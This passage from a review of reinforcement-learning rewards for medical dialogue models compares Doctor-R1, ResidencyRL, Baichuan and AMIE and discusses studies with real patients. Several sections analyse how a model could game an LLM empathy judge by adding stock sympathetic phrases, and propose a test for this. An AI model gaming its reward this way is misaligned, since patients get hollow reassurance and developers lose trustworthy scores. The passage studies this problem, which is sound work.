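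| Version | MAQuE accuracy | MAQuE empathy | MAQuE clarity | HealthBench accuracy | HealthBench communication quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 49 | 43.2 | 66.0 | 28.6 | 49.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | – | – | 32.4 | 57.3 |
| Without the process reward | 52 | 63.2 | 65.0 | 34.4 | 60.0 |
| Doctor-R1 | 60 | 93.8 | 69.8 | 37.8 | 64.2 |

Removing the process reward lowered accuracy from 60 to 52 and empathy from 93.8 to 63.2, but both stayed above the untrained model's scores, so rewarding only the diagnosis didn't make this model colder. Part of its improvement may have come from imitating example dialogues, since supervised fine-tuning alone produced most of the rise in HealthBench communication quality from 49.4 to 60.0. That would fit the earlier calculation, in which a diagnosis reward barely changes a model's manner after fine-tuning.

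In another version, Lai and colleagues kept the process reward but set the weights for empathy and humility to zero. The score on HealthBench's communication cases fell from 47.2 to 39.4, almost as low as with no process reward (39.1). The remaining scores, for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, evidently did little to improve communication. Handling of emergencies hardly changed. Removing only the veto raised the share of unsafe replies from 0.8% to 1.8%, a 125% increase but only about five more unsafe replies in 500 cases.

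The reward combines empathy and clarity in one score, but on MAQuE, empathy rose by 51 points over the untrained model and clarity by only 4. Clarity could have improved more, since GPT-4.1 scored 77.8 on it. A combined score can reward a reassuring sentence even if the patient can't follow the rest of the message.

Some of these numbers are questionable. All the MAQuE accuracies are whole numbers, which suggests that the test used 100 cases. If so, the standard error of the difference between 60 and 52 is roughly 7 points, so chance could explain that gap, though it couldn't easily explain a 30-point gap in empathy. The HealthBench results also seem to contain a copying error. Two versions, one trained with a different algorithm and one with a simpler way of looking up past consultations, have identical scores on all 13 measures, to two decimal places.

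### ResidencyRL's score for a whole visit

Google's ResidencyRL starts from a much stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and gives one reward at the end of the visit. The model talks with a simulated patient, then submits a diagnosis, a judgement of urgency, a management plan and notes for a clinician. It can also write a plain-language summary for the patient. Another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gives 26 separate scores, and Liévin and colleagues combine them as

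R = 3 × (2/9 D + 3/9 M + 1/9 H + 1/9 C + 1/9 N + 1/9 S) − P

D stands for diagnosis, M for management, H for history-taking, C for communication, N for the clinical notes and S for conversational style. Each ranges from 0 to 1. P is the total of any penalties, up to 3.

The judge gives most scores on a scale from 1 to 5, so one point is a quarter of the range. An extra point for diagnosis adds 3 × 2/9 × 1/4, or about 0.167. Communication is the average of three equally weighted scores, so an extra point for responding to the patient's emotions adds 3 × 1/9 × 1/3 × 1/4, or about 0.028. The next table gives the same calculation for other scores.

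| One extra point for | Adds to the reward |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.167 |
| Overall quality of the management plan | 0.075 |
| Judging how urgent the problem is | 0.050 |
| Natural questioning | 0.042 |
| Responding to emotions | 0.028 |
| Follow-up, including safety-netting | 0.025 |
| Social and lifestyle history | 0.021 |

One extra point for diagnosis therefore raises the reward as much as six extra points for responding to emotions. Asking for something the patient has already said lowers the reward by 0.083, as much as losing three points for responding to emotions.

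The penalties are much larger. The model loses 2 points for inventing a symptom or finding and 3 for recommending something harmful. In cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, it also loses 3 for missing a red flag. Because the total can't exceed 3, a model that has missed a red flag loses nothing more if it then invents a finding. A penalty for long conversations rises from 0.1 at 30 turns to 1 at 40. Without it, the model went through exhaustive lists of symptoms.

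#### Tasks without a score

Epstein and Street's framework has six functions of communication, and ResidencyRL's three communication scores correspond to the first three: fostering the relationship, exchanging information and responding to emotions. The score for the second function covers only gathering information, not giving it. The paper's description of the communication score mentions shared decision-making, but none of the three scores measures it directly. The closest is the relationship score, which includes respect for the patient's autonomy. No score covers whether the patient understood what she was told or how well the model explained its uncertainty to her. The judge scores whether the clinical notes are comprehensible, but those are for clinicians.

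One penalty may even discourage shared decision-making. The model loses 2 points if it reveals to the patient the plan it wrote for the clinician. That is six times the difference between the best and worst possible communication scores (0.33). The penalty makes sense if a clinician will review the plan and discuss it with the patient, but a model trained this way wouldn't be ready to handle the whole consultation alone.

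In the case of the woman with swollen lips, for example, the model finds out which blood pressure drug she takes and correctly concludes that it caused the swelling. It writes in its plan that she should stop the drug immediately and go to the emergency department. But it tells her that it can't give a final diagnosis and that "a provider will be with you shortly". The judge scores safety-netting by reading the plan and the notes, so a high score doesn't mean that the patient heard any of the advice.

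#### Training and results

ResidencyRL trained on about 57,000 generated cases covering 81 common complaints and requests. Most were ordinary online consultations. In about 5,000, the patient revealed a crucial fact only if the model specifically asked for it. In about 2,600, the patient behaved in ways that could lead a doctor to make an unsafe decision, such as playing down the symptoms of a heart attack.

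Liévin and colleagues used 200 new ordinary cases and 200 new difficult ones to compare the model before and after training, with the same kind of judge as in training.

| Measure | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Difficult, before | Difficult, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis scored 4 or 5 | 86.4% | 88.4% | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| Management plan (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 4.52 | 3.94 | 4.51 |
| Responding to emotions (1 to 5) | 2.63 | 3.06 | 2.74 | 3.57 |
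| Social and lifestyle history (1 to 5) | 1.31 | 2.64 | 1.57 | 2.67 |
| Missed a red flag | – | – | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Underestimated the urgency | – | – | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The trained model still missed a red flag in almost a third of the difficult cases. Its score of 3.06 for responding to emotions is close to the level that the judge's instructions describe as "professional but formulaic".

The judge's scores aren't strong evidence that a model trained to raise them has improved, so the most useful test is a blind comparison by physicians. They read pairs of conversations about 97 clinician-written cases without knowing which model produced each conversation. Both models ran inside a system that Google's experts had already tuned for the untrained model.

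| What the physicians compared | Preferred the trained model | Preferred the untrained model | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 87.6% | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| Empathy and tone | 29.9% | 8.2% | 62% |
| Natural conversation | 47.4% | 3.1% | 49.5% |
| Safety of the plan | 42.3% | 3.1% | 54.6% |

The physicians preferred the trained model's information gathering in 90.7% of cases and its diagnostic assessment in 66.0%, apparently mainly because it was more thorough. Training didn't make the model seem colder to them, but in most cases they saw no difference in empathy. They were also only reading transcripts, and a patient might mind twenty turns of questions more than they did.

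Liévin and colleagues didn't train a version on the diagnosis alone, so these results don't isolate the effect of scoring the conversation. They did test whether the untrained model could learn from examples. It scored 0.51 for communication on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.54 after reading five of the best consultations from training. The trained model scored 0.61. Training with the reward therefore improved communication more than reading good examples did, but the experiment can't show which parts of the reward were responsible.

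### Scoring parts of a consultation

The Chinese company Baichuan scores parts of a consultation separately. Its 2025 model, M2, trained on fragments of consultations, and a language model generated grading criteria for each fragment. Its 2026 successor, M3, splits the consultation into four stages: asking questions, listing possible diagnoses, ordering tests and making the final diagnosis. Each stage has its own reward, and the model has to do well enough in one to move on to the next. This makes it clearer which part of a consultation earned the reward. However, according to Liévin and colleagues, neither model learned to plan treatment as a separate task, and a reward for each stage can miss problems that only show up over a whole visit.

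A process reward can also ignore the patient's experience entirely. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Assistant*, describe a model from the Chinese company Baidu that suggests questions to physicians. (They are not the group that tested how models respond to wrong suggestions.) At each turn, its reward is

R = similarity to a reference − λn

The reference is a model-written example of good reasoning followed by a good question. Here n is the number of diagnoses and pieces of information the model brings in that don't appear in a guideline-based record for the patient's symptom, and λ is the penalty for each. If the record for tingling hands didn't mention the patient's fears, planning to ask the bus driver about hers would lower the reward. That may be acceptable in a tool for physicians, who can ask her themselves, but it would be a bad reward for a model that talks to patients without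 a physician.

#### Comparing the models on HealthBench

HealthBench covers more than the diagnosis, with separate scores for accuracy, completeness, communication quality, instruction following and context awareness. But most of its cases aren't multi-turn dialogues, as Guo and colleagues point out, so it is a poor test of how well a model interviews patients.

Lai and colleagues report that Doctor-R1 beat Baichuan-M2, which is four times its size, by 25 points on HealthBench's communication cases. This can't be right as it stands, because Baichuan-M2's overall score of 33.2 is an average of its scores on seven groups of cases, all of which are below 29. On communication quality across all cases, Doctor-R1 leads by a more believable 64.2 to 58.0.

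On 300 harder cases, Doctor-R1 had the highest score for communication quality, at 63.9, but scored only 18.7 overall. Baichuan-M2 scored 60.3 for communication and 23.7 overall, and GPT-5 scored 60.8 and 29.6. Doctor-R1's better communication didn't make up for its weaker medical performance on these cases. All the scores are from 2025, and the best current models are much stronger than any of these.

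### Whether diagnosis and conversation compete

In these experiments, models mostly got better at communication without getting worse at diagnosis. Doctor-R1 and ResidencyRL improved at both. On a separate benchmark of patients who return for follow-up visits, ResidencyRL raised the patient communication score from 83.7% to 92.2%, while the score for diagnosis and management stayed at about 90%. Since each skill could improve without the other, a developer who wants both should probably reward both.

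But neither group tried a range of weights to find where more reward for communication starts to lower accuracy. Both also started from models with a lot of room to improve at talking to patients. A model that was already good at both diagnosis and talking to patients might have to get worse at one to improve at the other.

Correct diagnosis and good consultation are most likely to compete for time. Oncologists who reviewed 100 of ResidencyRL's conversations about cancer found that it often asked several questions in one message. They thought this could overwhelm a patient who had just learned she might have cancer, and lead to less complete answers. The length penalty may encourage the model to group questions this way, because it counts turns rather than questions.

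In the conversation with the woman with swollen lips, the model three times asks two questions in one message and gets an answer only to the first. It asks about ibuprofen and stomach pain, later about allergies and swelling in her family, and then about pregnancy and other chronic illnesses. It never returns to the unanswered questions. The answers to two of them could have pointed to a hereditary cause of swelling, which the model lists among the possible diagnoses. The final diagnosis was still correct, so the diagnosis score wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong.

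#### Small weights can have large effects

Communication can affect training more than its low weight in ResidencyRL's reward might suggest, because GRPO can magnify small differences in reward, as it did with the 0.03 deducted for a question. How much it magnifies them depends on how else the attempts at a case differ. If four of eight attempts score 4 for responding to emotions, the other four score 2 and everything else is equal, the rewards differ by only 0.056 but the advantages are +1 and −1.

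Now suppose half of the attempts in each group also get the diagnosis badly wrong, scoring 1 for it instead of 5. The diagnosis then accounts for nearly all the variation in reward, and the emotional response raises or lowers an attempt's advantage by only about 0.08.

Communication matters most in cases where the model reliably gets the diagnosis right, and these cases become more common as training progresses. This could be one reason why ResidencyRL's communication score was still rising at the end of training, after its history-taking score had levelled off. It also means the model may learn to exploit a weakness in the judge, such as a bias toward certain phrases, even though the communication score has a small weight.

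### When warm phrases satisfy the judge

The results from MAQuE suggest that a judge of empathy could have such a weakness. UltraMedical had the highest empathy score but poor accuracy in the tests by Gong and colleagues. It also came last or second to last for clarity, coherence and keeping to the role of a doctor. The coherence score falls when a doctor contradicts what the patient has said or asks for the same information again. Patients might not feel that such a doctor was listening, even if she sounded kind.

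This can happen partly because the empathy judge is instructed to assess whether the doctor's questions are respectful, gentle, reassuring and genuinely concerned, but not whether the doctor noticed or acted on the patient's worries. The bus driver's first message mentioned that the tingling kept waking her. If a model replied, "That sounds so frightening. Does it ever wake you at night?", the judge could give it a high mark for empathy even though she had already answered that question.

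UltraMedical didn't train on this judge, so its score didn't come from gaming the reward. But a model that did train on the judge could raise its score by adding a sympathetic phrase to every question, which is easier than learning what a patient fears.

MAQuE also penalizes some good communication. Its score for keeping to the doctor's role drops if the doctor gives any diagnosis, medical reasoning or advice, because the benchmark tests only questioning. A model trained with that score as a reward would learn not to explain why it was asking.

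The same model can get very different empathy scores when different groups test it. Gong and colleagues scored Baichuan-M2's empathy at 43 out of 100 on MAQuE, while Lai and colleagues, using the benchmark's official scoring program, scored it at 65. The model's accuracy was almost the same in both tests, at 58% and 57%. Small differences in empathy scores between models tested by different groups are therefore hard to interpret.

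### Agreement between judges and people

The empathy scores from MAQuE's judge correlated almost perfectly with ratings from people without medical training, but the comparison covered only four models, including a version of UltraMedical. If the correlation is between the models' average scores, as seems likely, one model with a very high empathy score could account for most of it. The agreement also doesn't rule out that a model could raise its score just by using certain phrases, because the human raters may have liked the same phrases, and none of them was a patient waiting for a diagnosis.

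Doctor-R1's judge agreed much less well with doctors. On 40 cases, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 with GPT-4.1's and 0.24 with those of two licensed physicians. Lai and colleagues describe this agreement as moderate to high and point out that all three judges put Doctor-R1 at or near the top. But a correlation of 0.24 is low for a judge used in training, which has to tell better attempts from worse ones.

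Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the judge's scores and the physicians' opinions both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.24 among attempts at the same case. The judge's favourite of eight attempts would then be, on average, 0.34 standard deviations better than a typical attempt in the physicians' opinion. The physicians' own favourite of the eight would be 1.42 standard deviations better.

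Training can still work with a judge like this if its mistakes are random, because they tend to cancel out over thousands of conversations. But a systematic mistake, such as always giving an extra point for "I'm so sorry to hear that", will make the model use the phrase more often as training continues.

ResidencyRL's results suggest that a model judge was systematically biased towards the trained model. For the 97 cases in the physicians' comparison, Liévin and colleagues also had the judge grade both conversations against criteria written for each case. Where the physicians preferred the trained model, the judge typically scored it 0.61 points higher than the untrained one. In the other 12 cases, where the physicians preferred the untrained model or had no preference, the judge still typically scored the trained model 0.31 points higher. The judge therefore distinguished between the two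 groups of cases despite its bias, which Liévin and colleagues think probably arose because the model had trained on scores from similar judges.

The judge scores different parts of the visit in separate calls, so that a warm tone is less likely to raise the score for the choice of drug. The instructions for the communication score put generic empathy in the middle of the scale. In a later test, a model that said something like "Thank you for sharing" after every reply couldn't get full marks for natural questioning.

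Errors that the models share are harder to prevent. In Doctor-R1's training, Qwen3-8B played the doctor, the patient and the judge. In ResidencyRL's, Gemini models played all three and also wrote the cases. If these models all treat a sympathetic phrase as proof of empathy, for example, nothing in the training loop would detect the error. A developer could test for this particular error by taking a consultation that doctors and patients consider poor, adding a kind phrase to every turn and having the judge grade it again. If the score rises much, the model in training can raise its own score the same way.

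## What studies with real people have found

Tests with real people can reveal errors that a model shares with its simulated patient and its judge. Patient actors and clinic patients have mostly liked talking to medical dialogue models, and the models' diagnoses have compared well with doctors'. But members of the public who used a model to work out what was wrong did worse than those who searched the internet. Few studies have followed patients long enough to see whether they understood the advice or got better.

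### AMIE and the patient actors

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 primary care doctors with AMIE, a Google language model trained for medical dialogue. Patient actors in Canada and India played 159 cases. For each case, an actor had one text chat with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. The actors and specialists rated the conversations, and the specialists also rated the diagnoses and plans.

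AMIE put the right diagnosis first more often than the doctors did, and it stayed more accurate no matter how many of its suggestions the specialists counted. It also got significantly better ratings on 30 of the specialists' 32 criteria and 25 of the actors' 26, including those for empathy. The specialists saw no clear difference between AMIE and the doctors in whether they made things up or referred patients appropriately.

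When Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the transcripts of the doctors' chats, its diagnoses were about as accurate as those it made from its own chats. The doctors had drawn out enough information, and AMIE was more accurate because it interpreted that information better, not because it asked better questions. A model can therefore diagnose more accurately than doctors without being better at taking a history.

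The communication ratings are harder to interpret. Doctors rarely hold live consultations by typing, and these doctors had only two practice sessions. They also couldn't use their voices or faces to show concern. AMIE wrote much longer messages, which may have seemed more caring. Only ten cases involved patients with no worrying new diagnosis, although much of primary care consists of ruling disease out.

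AMIE was trained with simulated patients. The developers discarded dialogues that ended in a wrong diagnosis, but a critic model also gave feedback on empathy, professionalism and coherence. AMIE's high ratings, like ResidencyRL's results, therefore can't show that a model trained only for the diagnosis would communicate well.

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports a later test in which AMIE managed 100 cases over several visits. Specialists judged its management reasoning to be no worse than that of 21 primary care doctors. However, the patients were actors, who rated the treatment plans but did not have to follow them.

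### Real patients in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tried AMIE with patients who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before their appointment, and 98 of them then saw a clinician, who received the transcript and a summary. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, as Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

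This AMIE was a different system from the one tested with actors. It ran on Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models without medical fine-tuning and followed instructions that took it through five phases, from the opening complaint to a final check that the patient had understood. The study is therefore evidence of what careful instructions can do, but it provides little evidence about the effects of a training reward.

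#### Safety

A physician watched every chat live and could stop it if, for example, the patient was in danger or became very distressed. No physician had to do so in 100 chats, which is reassuring, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%. Clinic staff had also filtered out emergencies beforehand, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint.

The physicians did sometimes correct or add to a chat. The preprint describes three such remarks, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the number of such chats at up to six. In one chat, AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. In another, the physician clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. A reward for the diagnosis doesn't cover this kind of advice, known as safety-netting.

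Two patients had to leave the study during the chat because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related or mental health problem, although the clinic had recorded a different complaint for each. Their chats are a small example of why it matters to ask what else a patient wants to talk about.

#### Diagnoses and plans

Eight weeks later, physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE had listed it, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients. It was among AMIE's first three suggestions for 73 patients and came first for 55.

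These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 52 patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it depended on a clinician's judgement, and many of the clinicians had read AMIE's suggestions before the visit. If those suggestions influenced a clinician's diagnosis, they would have made AMIE look more accurate. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these patients than for the 46 with a confirming test, though the difference wasn't significant.

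AMIE also estimated how likely each diagnosis was as the chat went on. Its confidence rose by a similar amount whether its final list was right or wrong, and asking more questions didn't improve the conversations that ended with a wrong list. If AMIE had shown patients its confidence, the increase would not have helped them decide whether to believe its diagnoses.

Other physicians compared AMIE's lists and plans with the clinicians', without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of examining the patient, seeing the records and reading AMIE's transcript. Neither patients nor clinicians saw AMIE's plans, so the study can't show whether a patient would have understood or followed one.

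#### What the patients thought

Patients viewed AI more favourably after the chat, and still did after seeing the clinician. Most rated AMIE as polite and a good listener. But fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential, and fewer than half found it honest and trustworthy. The patients filled in the survey after the supervising physician had talked with them and cleared up any errors, so their favourable ratings may partly reflect how they felt about the physician.

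Physicians who read the transcripts rated AMIE higher than the patients did on all four criteria that both groups used, including empathy and how well AMIE dealt with the patient's concerns. The patients also gave lower ratings than actors had in earlier AMIE studies. A model judge also sees only the transcript, so it might rate AMIE too highly in the same way.

The clinicians returned 60 surveys, and in 44 of those cases they had read AMIE's material in time. In 33 of the 44, they found it helpful, and in 25 they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether these visits went better than they would have without AMIE. Google's parent company paid for the study.

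### From the model's answer to the patient's

In the Boston study, a clinician made the final decision. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when people have to rely on the model. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a sudden terrible headache. Participants had to decide what kind of care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered.

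The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from a list that doctors had drawn up.

| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
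|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, after the conversation | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The comparison group, who didn't use a model, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. If 33% of the people with a model succeeded, about 46% of those without one would have. Both groups chose the right level of care roughly 43% of the time. The models alone averaged 56% on this question, so they weren't especially good at it either.

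#### Where the information got lost

The first problem was that participants left out information the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the first message was incomplete in 16. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Participants had the whole scenario in front of them but didn't know which details mattered, and a doctor would have asked for the missing ones.

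Models also misinterpreted what people told them. Two participants described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss was larger. On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but at most half that share of participants put one in their final answer. A typical conversation mentioned 2.2 conditions, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random, so the models had not given them a good way to choose.

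#### What this means for accuracy as a target

Suppose, to simplify, that every correct final answer came from the model. The share of people who end up with a relevant condition is then

0.69 × 0.50 ≈ 0.35

where 0.69 is how often the model names one and 0.50 is how often the person adopts it. If the model named a relevant condition every time but explained it no better, the result would be 50%. If it diagnosed no better but explained so well that everyone adopted the relevant condition, the result would be 69%. For these users, clearer explanations had more to offer than perfect diagnosis.

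An outcome reward for the diagnosis affects only the first factor, so many conversations that left the participant with the wrong conclusion would receive the full reward.

The fall from 95% to under 35% probably exaggerates the problem, though. An answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, which favoured long lists, and participants listed only 1.3 conditions on average. They were also paid £2.25 to consider someone else's symptoms. People who are ill themselves might read the advice more carefully, or might be too frightened to take it in. The trial ended when participants wrote down their answers, so it measured their decisions about care but not what they would have done next.

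### Why simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues also ran the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. They told it to behave like a patient without medical knowledge, consult one of the three models and answer the same two questions. These simulated participants named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real ones.

A simulation that was too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios were hardest. The researchers tested how well simulated participants' scores on each scenario predicted real participants' scores. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario on which simulated participants scored 10 points higher was also 10 points easier for real people, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship. The slopes for the three models were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, and between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing the level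 of care. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they give a developer little reason to trust the simulation.

The simulated participants were also too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Real people disagreed much more. If a developer rewarded a model based on the decisions of simulated patients like these, most groups of attempts would get identical rewards, and a model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from them.

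Scores on medical exam questions did not predict the results any better. On some topics, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

One likely reason is that the simulated patient is itself a language model. It writes clear messages, reads the whole reply and has extensive medical knowledge, even when instructed to pretend otherwise. Tu and colleagues found a related weakness when they varied their own simulated patients. AMIE coped with many personalities, but its diagnoses got worse when the patient had poor English. Designers can add such difficulties to a simulation once they know about them, but the real participants had difficulties that nobody had thought to include.

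### Asking before answering

Part of the first loss seems to be avoidable. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, offered a symptom checker to users of the Fitbit health app in the United States, and 13,917 people completed a conversation about their own symptoms. The system ran on Google's Gemini and gave each person a list of possible causes. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five styles of conversation:

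- In one, the user led, as in an ordinary chatbot.
- In two, the model went through the standard questions that doctors learn, either as a fixed set or skipping any that didn't apply.
- In two, the model chose its own questions, and either updated its list of causes after every answer or gave it only at the end.

A result counted as accurate if the first five suggestions included the diagnosis the user later reported getting from a clinician. All four interviewing styles were significantly more accurate than the user-led one, by about 28% on average. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

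By contrast, telling a model to cover the standard headings of a medical history made it less accurate with MAQuE's simulated patients. The two experiments used different models and instructions, so the patients may not explain the difference. But the difference is another reason to test with real people before deciding which questions to reward.

Breda and colleagues also had clinicians make diagnoses from 517 of the transcripts. SymptomAI had 2.56 times the clinicians' odds of including the reported diagnosis. But the clinicians couldn't ask questions of their own, so this again compares how well they interpreted a history that someone else had taken.

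Only 1,228 users, or 9%, reported a diagnosis. Some had one before the chat and may have described their symptoms with it in mind. Others saw SymptomAI's list first and might have repeated it to their doctor. These problems affect the overall accuracy more than the comparison between styles, because the researchers assigned the styles at random. In a separate sample of 1,509 people from the general US population, accuracy was 72.6%, so the result isn't limited to people who wear fitness trackers.

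SymptomAI doesn't address the second loss. Its score depends on whether the model listed the right disease, not on whether the user recognised it, understood it or sought suitable care. The three models in Bean and colleagues' study would also have looked much better than their users by that measure.

#### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and far more capable models have since replaced all three they tested. Newer models can probably infer more from an incomplete description, and they could ask for what is missing. But according to Breda and colleagues, the major consumer chatbots still let the user lead the conversation. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) makes a similar criticism and notes that clinicians have long used history-taking to turn a patient's first account into a well-formed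 problem.

Better diagnosis alone can't repair the second loss, and no one seems to have repeated the trial with current models. Bean and colleagues think that better models might improve people's results or might only widen the gap between the information a model has and what its users learn from it. ChatGPT Health, a newer product, still sometimes named a dangerous condition but recommended waiting in the triage test, which had no human users either.

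### Trials that looked beyond the diagnosis

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, the largest randomized trial of a chatbot with clinic patients, measured how well the visit went. In the trial, 2,069 patients at two health centres saw a specialist, some after talking to PreA, a chatbot that took their history and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who used PreA on their own and 4.4 minutes for those who didn't use it. Patients who used it on their own rated the ease of communication at 3.99, compared with 3.44 without PreA. The specialists' ratings of how well care was coordinated rose from 1.73 to 3.69, but the specialists could tell which patients came with a report.

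It would be useful to know how the chatbot, PreA, saved a minute of specialists' time. Patients lost nothing if specialists only spent less time on questions that PreA had already asked, but if they also spent less time explaining, patients may have lost something that the ratings didn't capture. PreA, which its developers designed with local patients and staff, outperformed a version with extra fine-tuning on local consultations. This might be because a model that imitates real doctors can learn their shortcuts along with their skills.

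Another trial recorded deaths and hospital admissions, but it tested a tool that advises clinicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that 14 patients (0.3%) whose clinicians had the tool died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 (0.4%) of the others. The odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have prevented most of these events or nearly doubled them. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied. Even this trial was too small to determine the effect on serious harm, so the Boston study, with only 98 patients, could not determine it either.

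Cotte and colleagues looked at patients' intentions and the care they actually got after using a symptom checker. According to Xi's (2026) summary in *2 Minute Medicine*, patients were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. The second result matters more, since feeling less uncertain is only an improvement if the assessment was sound.

Adherence has had less attention. In *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education*, Huang, Xin and colleagues (2026) set up a randomized trial of a chatbot that taught people with osteoporosis to manage their condition. This teaching is similar to the last part of a consultation, but the patients already had their diagnosis, so the trial couldn't test whether a model that is good at diagnosis also gets people to follow a treatment.

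Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced a trial in which Google and the US healthcare provider Included Health compare conversational AI with standard online care. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as ongoing. Unlike the Boston study, it has a comparison group, so it could show whether patients fare better or worse with the AI if the researchers measure more than diagnoses and satisfaction.

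### Checking prescriptions in Utah

Some patients already get treatment from an AI outside a trial. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. Physicians oversee the AI through three stages of review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). At about the same time, Utah added two other pilots, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

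The physicians review the AI's prescriptions, but it isn't clear whether anyone also checks the conversations that led to them. A physician who sees only the prescription and a summary can catch an unsuitable drug, but can't tell whether the AI failed to ask an important question or address a patient's worry.

Acne is a fairly safe condition to start with, but explanation still matters. Many acne treatments take weeks to work and irritate the skin at first. A patient who doesn't know this may decide after ten days that her cream is making things worse and throw it away. A physician who reviewed only the prescription would still count it as correct. A reviewer could read the chat to see whether the AI had warned her, but would have to ask her a few weeks later how she was using the cream to find out whether she had understood.

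## What a clinical dialogue objective should include

Training needs an objective that a program or a judge can apply as soon as a conversation ends, because a developer can't wait weeks to hear how a patient used her cream every time the model needs a score. The evidence on patients' health, decisions and rights points to seven elements, but they shouldn't all take the same form.

A scored term is part of the number that training is meant to raise. A limit rules out a particular failure, however well the model does otherwise. A watched figure is a measurement that the developer tracks but doesn't train the model on. When a score rises after a model has trained on it, the model may have improved or may have learned to exploit the score, so a watched figure is a better check.

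| Element | Reason to include it | Evidence | Usable measure | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, weighted by the harm of missing it | Better health | Good that missed diagnoses do harm; the weights are judgements | Match with the known answer, with a larger loss for dangerous diseases | Scored term, plus a limit on missed emergencies |
| Sufficient questioning | Better decisions | Good that the history matters; training results come from simulations | Red-flag questions; facts that would change the diagnosis or the plan | Limit for red flags, scored term for the rest |
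| Calibrated confidence | Better decisions | Good for general knowledge questions, thin in medicine | Squared penalty on stated probabilities | Scored term |
| Safety-netting | Better health | Weak, but the reasoning is sound | Whether the patient heard what to watch for, when to act and where to go | Limit |
| The patient's preferences | A right; better decisions | Strong for informed choices, weak for health | Whether the model disclosed the reasonable options; whether its advice fits what the patient values | Limit for disclosure, scored term for fit |
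| Understanding of the plan | Better health; a right | Some for memory, little for repeat-back | The patient's answer to a practical question | Scored term |
| Respect | A right | Small effect on how patients feel | Reports of contempt, pressure or deception; patients' ratings | Limit for mistreatment, warmth only watched |

Sufficient questioning covers facts that would change the plan, even if they wouldn't change the diagnosis. The bus driver's fear of multiple sclerosis changes what the model has to explain, so asking about it would earn credit, provided that the training cases include patients' fears.

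Disclosure is a limit in the table because explaining the options well to one patient doesn't make up for hiding them from another. Warmth is only monitored because a model can satisfy a judge with a few kind phrases. Leaving it out of training is cautious but not necessary, since Doctor-R1 and ResidencyRL both trained on an empathy score and improved.

Nobody has established the right weights for the scored terms. On MedConsultBench, Qiao and colleagues give history-taking 55% of a model's total score and diagnosis 20%. ResidencyRL's reward instead gives diagnosis twice the weight of history-taking.

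### When a gain pays for a failure

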